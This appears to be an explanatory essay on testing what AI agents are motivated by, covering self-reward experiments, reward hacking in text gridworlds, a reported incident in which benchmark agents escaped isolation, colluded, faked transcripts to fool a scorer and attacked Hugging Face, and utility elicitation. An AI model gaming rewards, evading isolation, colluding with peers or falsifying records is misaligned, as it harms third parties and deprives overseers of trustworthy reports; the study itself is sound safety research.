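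In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had Qwen3.5-2B rate each of its answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the reward for the answer. The rating itself earned reward only for being a valid number, so the model had no direct incentive to give high grades. The 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with two wordings of the request for a rating, but they produced very different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and one began announcing that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project. The rewards changed as each model changed, so the runs shared a rule for setting rewards but not the rewards themselves. Even so, nobody could have predicted these models from the rule.

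### Gridworlds with a hidden score

A reviewer can also measure how well a model does what its designers wanted, without asking about its motives. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) does this with text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017. Some of the games have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one that tracks what the designers intended. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It gets reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also collect that reward by stepping back and forth over one tile.

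| Model in Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no training on the game | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the game | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, after training on observed reward | about 22 | about 0 |

GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop, but it did not maximise observed reward, because the model that completed laps earned more. The prompts didn't mention any goal, so confusion could explain some of the failures. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without that instruction.

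The trained models are more informative because they had no such gap between observed and hidden reward before training. Their loop earned an observed reward of about 22, close to the 24 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by completing laps. Cheating therefore earned nearly as much observed reward as doing the job, and training reinforced the strategy that the models found first. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models never tried completing laps because they were competent enough to find a nearby source of reward at once and then stopped exploring.

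Çağatan and Zhao tried standard remedies, including an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps, prompts that encourage exploration, and a longer memory of past moves, but the models they tested still settled on the same strategies. A small bonus for random behaviour had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the models incoherent. Larger models did somewhat better in another game, where the agent can take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is present. After training, the 14B model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25.

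A good hidden score can also mislead. In a game about shutdown, one tile may switch the agent off, and the agent should not try to avoid this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the best possible hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it walked into the tile, marked "I", because it mistook it for an item to collect. If it had understood what the tile did, it might have walked around it. A reviewer who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model accepted shutdown.

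### An observed case

In July 2026, OpenAI was running many agents on a cybersecurity benchmark that required each agent to exploit a given weakness and capture a "flag". OpenAI had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

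Investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents could already produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they put a lot of effort into faking or editing those transcripts. The actual scoring rule can't explain this effort, but the agents' beliefs about the scorer can, so the behaviour counts as reward-seeking.

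Some of what happened doesn't fit the idea that each agent was maximising its own score. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. Other agents had little to lose, and agents acting as recruiters told them so, but Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers". The evidence comes from what agents did and wrote. Nobody tested whether agents given the opposite belief about the scorer would have left Hugging Face alone.

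### Utilities inferred from a model's choices

A more direct approach is to ask a model which outcomes it prefers and work backwards to a utility function, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for people. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models pairs of outcomes described in words and asked which they preferred, with the options in both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome $x$ has a utility that varies randomly around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

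$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

A utility function fitted to a model's choices between pairs of outcomes can fail to fit, unlike one that just records what an agent does. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and a mean and a variance for each outcome can't reproduce every possible set of answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted better and contained fewer cycles, and that these models valued gambles at close to their expected utility. Some of the preferences were disturbing, including cases in which a model valued itself above some people or valued lives differently by country. The researchers also trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens'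 assembly, which reduced its political bias.

Asking a model to choose between pairs of options can confuse its preferences with the effect of the order in which the options appear. Suppose a model always chooses A when A comes first, and chooses it 40% of the time when it comes second. Averaging over both orders gives 70%, which looks like a moderate preference for A, even though the model rejects A 60% of the time when it comes second. A model that always picks the first option averages 50% for every pair, so it looks indifferent between any two outcomes, including saving a life and losing one.

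Small differences in utility can also imply large exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people affected. If two groups have the curves $0.1 \ln N$ and $0.1 \ln N + 0.2$, one life in the second group is worth $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, lives in the first. Rewording the question may shift the measured utility by at least that 0.2 difference.

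Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' answers about cultural values changed greatly with how the questions were presented. Presentation also seemed to matter in the experiments where models tended to take whatever number of tokens a form had already filled in. Even if a model's answers were consistent, it might not act on them, since a model that wants to please its grader has a reason to give the answers it expects the grader to like.

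### What a reviewer could learn from each test

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether to approve the clinic's agent. Training may have made the agent care about patients' health, or only given it a habit of writing good log entries. It may instead seek a high score, either for its own sake or so that the clinic keeps using it while it pursues some other aim. The table shows the expected result of each test in each case.

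| Test | Cares about health | Habit of writing good entries | Seeks score for its own sake | Seeks score to stay in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure health separately, where falsifying the log is easy | Health stays good | Health suffers | Health suffers | Health suffers |
| Teach two copies opposite beliefs about what the scorer rewards | Little difference | Little difference | Copies behave differently | Copies behave differently |
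| Convince the agent that scoring has ended for good | No change | No change | May try to restart the scoring | Turns to its other aim |
| Ask it to choose between outcomes | Chooses health | Hard to predict | Chooses what it thinks earns approval | Chooses what it thinks earns approval |

The reviewer can run the first test without a theory of motives, but only if the agent has a real opportunity to cheat and the reviewer has a better measure of health than the log. The second test can reveal a reward-seeker that the first would miss because its scorer happens to reward good care. The third would distinguish the two kinds of reward-seeker if the reviewer could make the agent believe the test's premise.

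If the second test finds no difference, the reviewer should check that the copies recalled their new beliefs while scheduling patients, and not only when asked about those beliefs. Running the test on checkpoints from before and after training also helps, because a bias in the documents would affect both.
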